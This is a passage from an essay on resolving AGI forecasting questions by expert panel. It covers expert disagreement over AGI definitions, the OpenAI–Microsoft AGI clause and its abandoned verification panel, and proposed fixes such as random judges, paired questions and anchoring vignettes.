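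The release of GPT-6 Astra in September widened the argument. Several specialists consulted for Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) and Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) disagreed about the standard for AGI at least as much as about the model itself.

| Person | Does AGI exist? | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | Yes, since the language models of 2023 or earlier | An open-ended range of tasks |
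| Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer | Not yet | Learning well from far less reading and computing power |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Very doubtful | All human cognitive abilities, including those of an eight-year-old |
| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | Not on the public evidence | No definition is stable enough to judge by |

Even one judge can be inconsistent. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said earlier in the year that AGI had been achieved. His example was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. In September he wrote that AGI "has arrived" with Astra. A forecasting question that named Huang as its judge would have had two possible resolution dates within a few months. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that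 neither Huang in September nor Greg Brockman, who made a similar remark about Astra, gave a definition or a test.

Some judges also have a reason to prefer one answer. Huang sells the chips that run these models. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who have said so publicly may be reluctant to call a scaled-up model AGI because it could hurt their reputations.

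LEAP's panel may still be able to decide. Most of the people in the dispute disagree because they have no shared definition, and LEAP gives its panel one. Chen and colleagues and their critics could probably agree that Astra did not meet it. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded at 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Those tasks are not a sample of anyone's job, but the score gives little reason to think that Astra outperformed top professionals in every desk occupation. Deciding will be hardest when a machine meets the definition in most occupations and people dispute the last few.

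Public discussion has no such definition. In autumn 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the experts, 45% thought this likely and 49% thought it unlikely. A respondent could have chosen "unlikely" because they expected AGI not to exist by then, or because they expected it to exist but scientists to still disagree about it.

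### The OpenAI–Microsoft panel

For six months, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on a panel's verdict about AGI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology were to end or change when OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the two companies tried to define that point. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to documents that the news site The Information reported in 2024, a later agreement defined it as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

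A profit test is easier to check than a test of intelligence, but it doesn't measure how intelligent a system is. OpenAI could pass it with a successful product that has narrow abilities, and might fail it with a brilliant machine that it gave away.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. In its announcement, OpenAI did not explain who would choose the experts or what definition they would use.

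On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract so that its terms no longer depend on AGI. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) states that no independent panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Four months later, Brockman could talk about the "AGI era" without affecting either company's rights.

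Although OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, their decision to abandon the panel is limited evidence that it was unworkable, because it never verified anything. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon. Still, when the companies wanted more predictable terms, they chose calendar dates over a judgement about AGI. Dates suit a contract, which only has to set when payments stop, but they would be useless in a forecasting question about what machines can do.

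### Repairing panel-resolved questions

Choosing judges at random is the easiest fix. The Resolution Council's founders proposed it in 2019, suggesting that they could keep adding members and draw different ones for each verdict. Nobody would then know in advance whom to lobby, and no single stubborn person would decide many questions. LEAP has tried something similar by inviting experts from lists it compiles by stated criteria, but those invited can decline. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who took part. The institute adjusts its published averages for such differences.

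Choosing judges at random removes individual quirks, but not a change that all experts share. A larger panel can amplify the effect of such a change. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of accepting that a machine meets the standard, but a few years later has only a 40% chance of accepting the same machine. If the judges decide independently, the chance of a majority for "yes" changes as follows.

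| Number of judges | At 60% each | At 40% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With 101 judges, chance hardly affects the verdict, so a moderate rise in the standard changes it from an almost certain "yes" to an almost certain "no".

Paired questions deal with a different problem. titotal suggested asking each expert for the chance of each scenario, the chance that the panel will choose it, and the share of the panel that will agree if the expert turns out to be right. The answers would separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about judges. If an expert answers 23% for rapid progress, 36% for a panel verdict of "rapid", and 90% for that verdict if progress really is rapid, the remaining number follows:

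*f* = (0.36 − 0.23 × 0.90) / 0.77 ≈ 0.20

The expert thinks the panel has a 20% chance of calling progress rapid when it isn't. The forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored against that verdict, but to score the conditional answer, somebody has to decide whether progress really was rapid, which is the dispute the panel was meant to avoid. Even so, readers would have known from the unscored answers what the 23% meant.

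The 2022 tournament and its follow-up survey amounted to an accidental trial of paired questions, and either question alone would not have revealed the threefold gap between the answers. A proper trial would use the same definition, year and people for both questions. With a few more minutes of its experts' time, LEAP could do this for AGI by asking both when a system will meet its written definition and when most of the panel will agree that one has.

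Only fixed example cases, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes, would measure whether the panel's standard had moved. In a study published in 2004 by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues, people in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in their government, and rated the same set of fictional citizens. The Chinese respondents rated themselves higher than the Mexican respondents did, but they also rated the fictional citizens higher. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

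An AI panel could do the same with a set of described or recorded systems. Suppose that 60% of panellists in 2026 say an imaginary world matches the rapid scenario. In 2030, only 40% say so about the same description, while 45% say the real world matches the rapid scenario. The 2030 panel therefore considers the real world further along than the imaginary one, which 60% of the 2026 panel had called rapid. By the standards of 2026, a majority would very probably have chosen "rapid" for the real world too, even though fewer than half of the 2030 panel did.

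The cases need to include borderline ones, where a change of standard is most likely to show. Recordings of real work would be better than descriptions, which later panellists may read differently. Some of the change in ratings might be justified, if experts have since learned that an ability in one of the cases is less impressive than it looked. Asking panellists for their reasons would help distinguish this from a raised standard.

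No large AI panel seems to have asked its members to rate fixed cases. LEAP already has much of what it would need to do this, since 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's impact on society in both 2025 and 2026. Those answers show how their forecasts changed, but LEAP would need them to rate the same cases more than once to see whether their standards changed. The institute would have to start soon, because ratings from 2030 can show a change only when compared with earlier ratings of the same cases.
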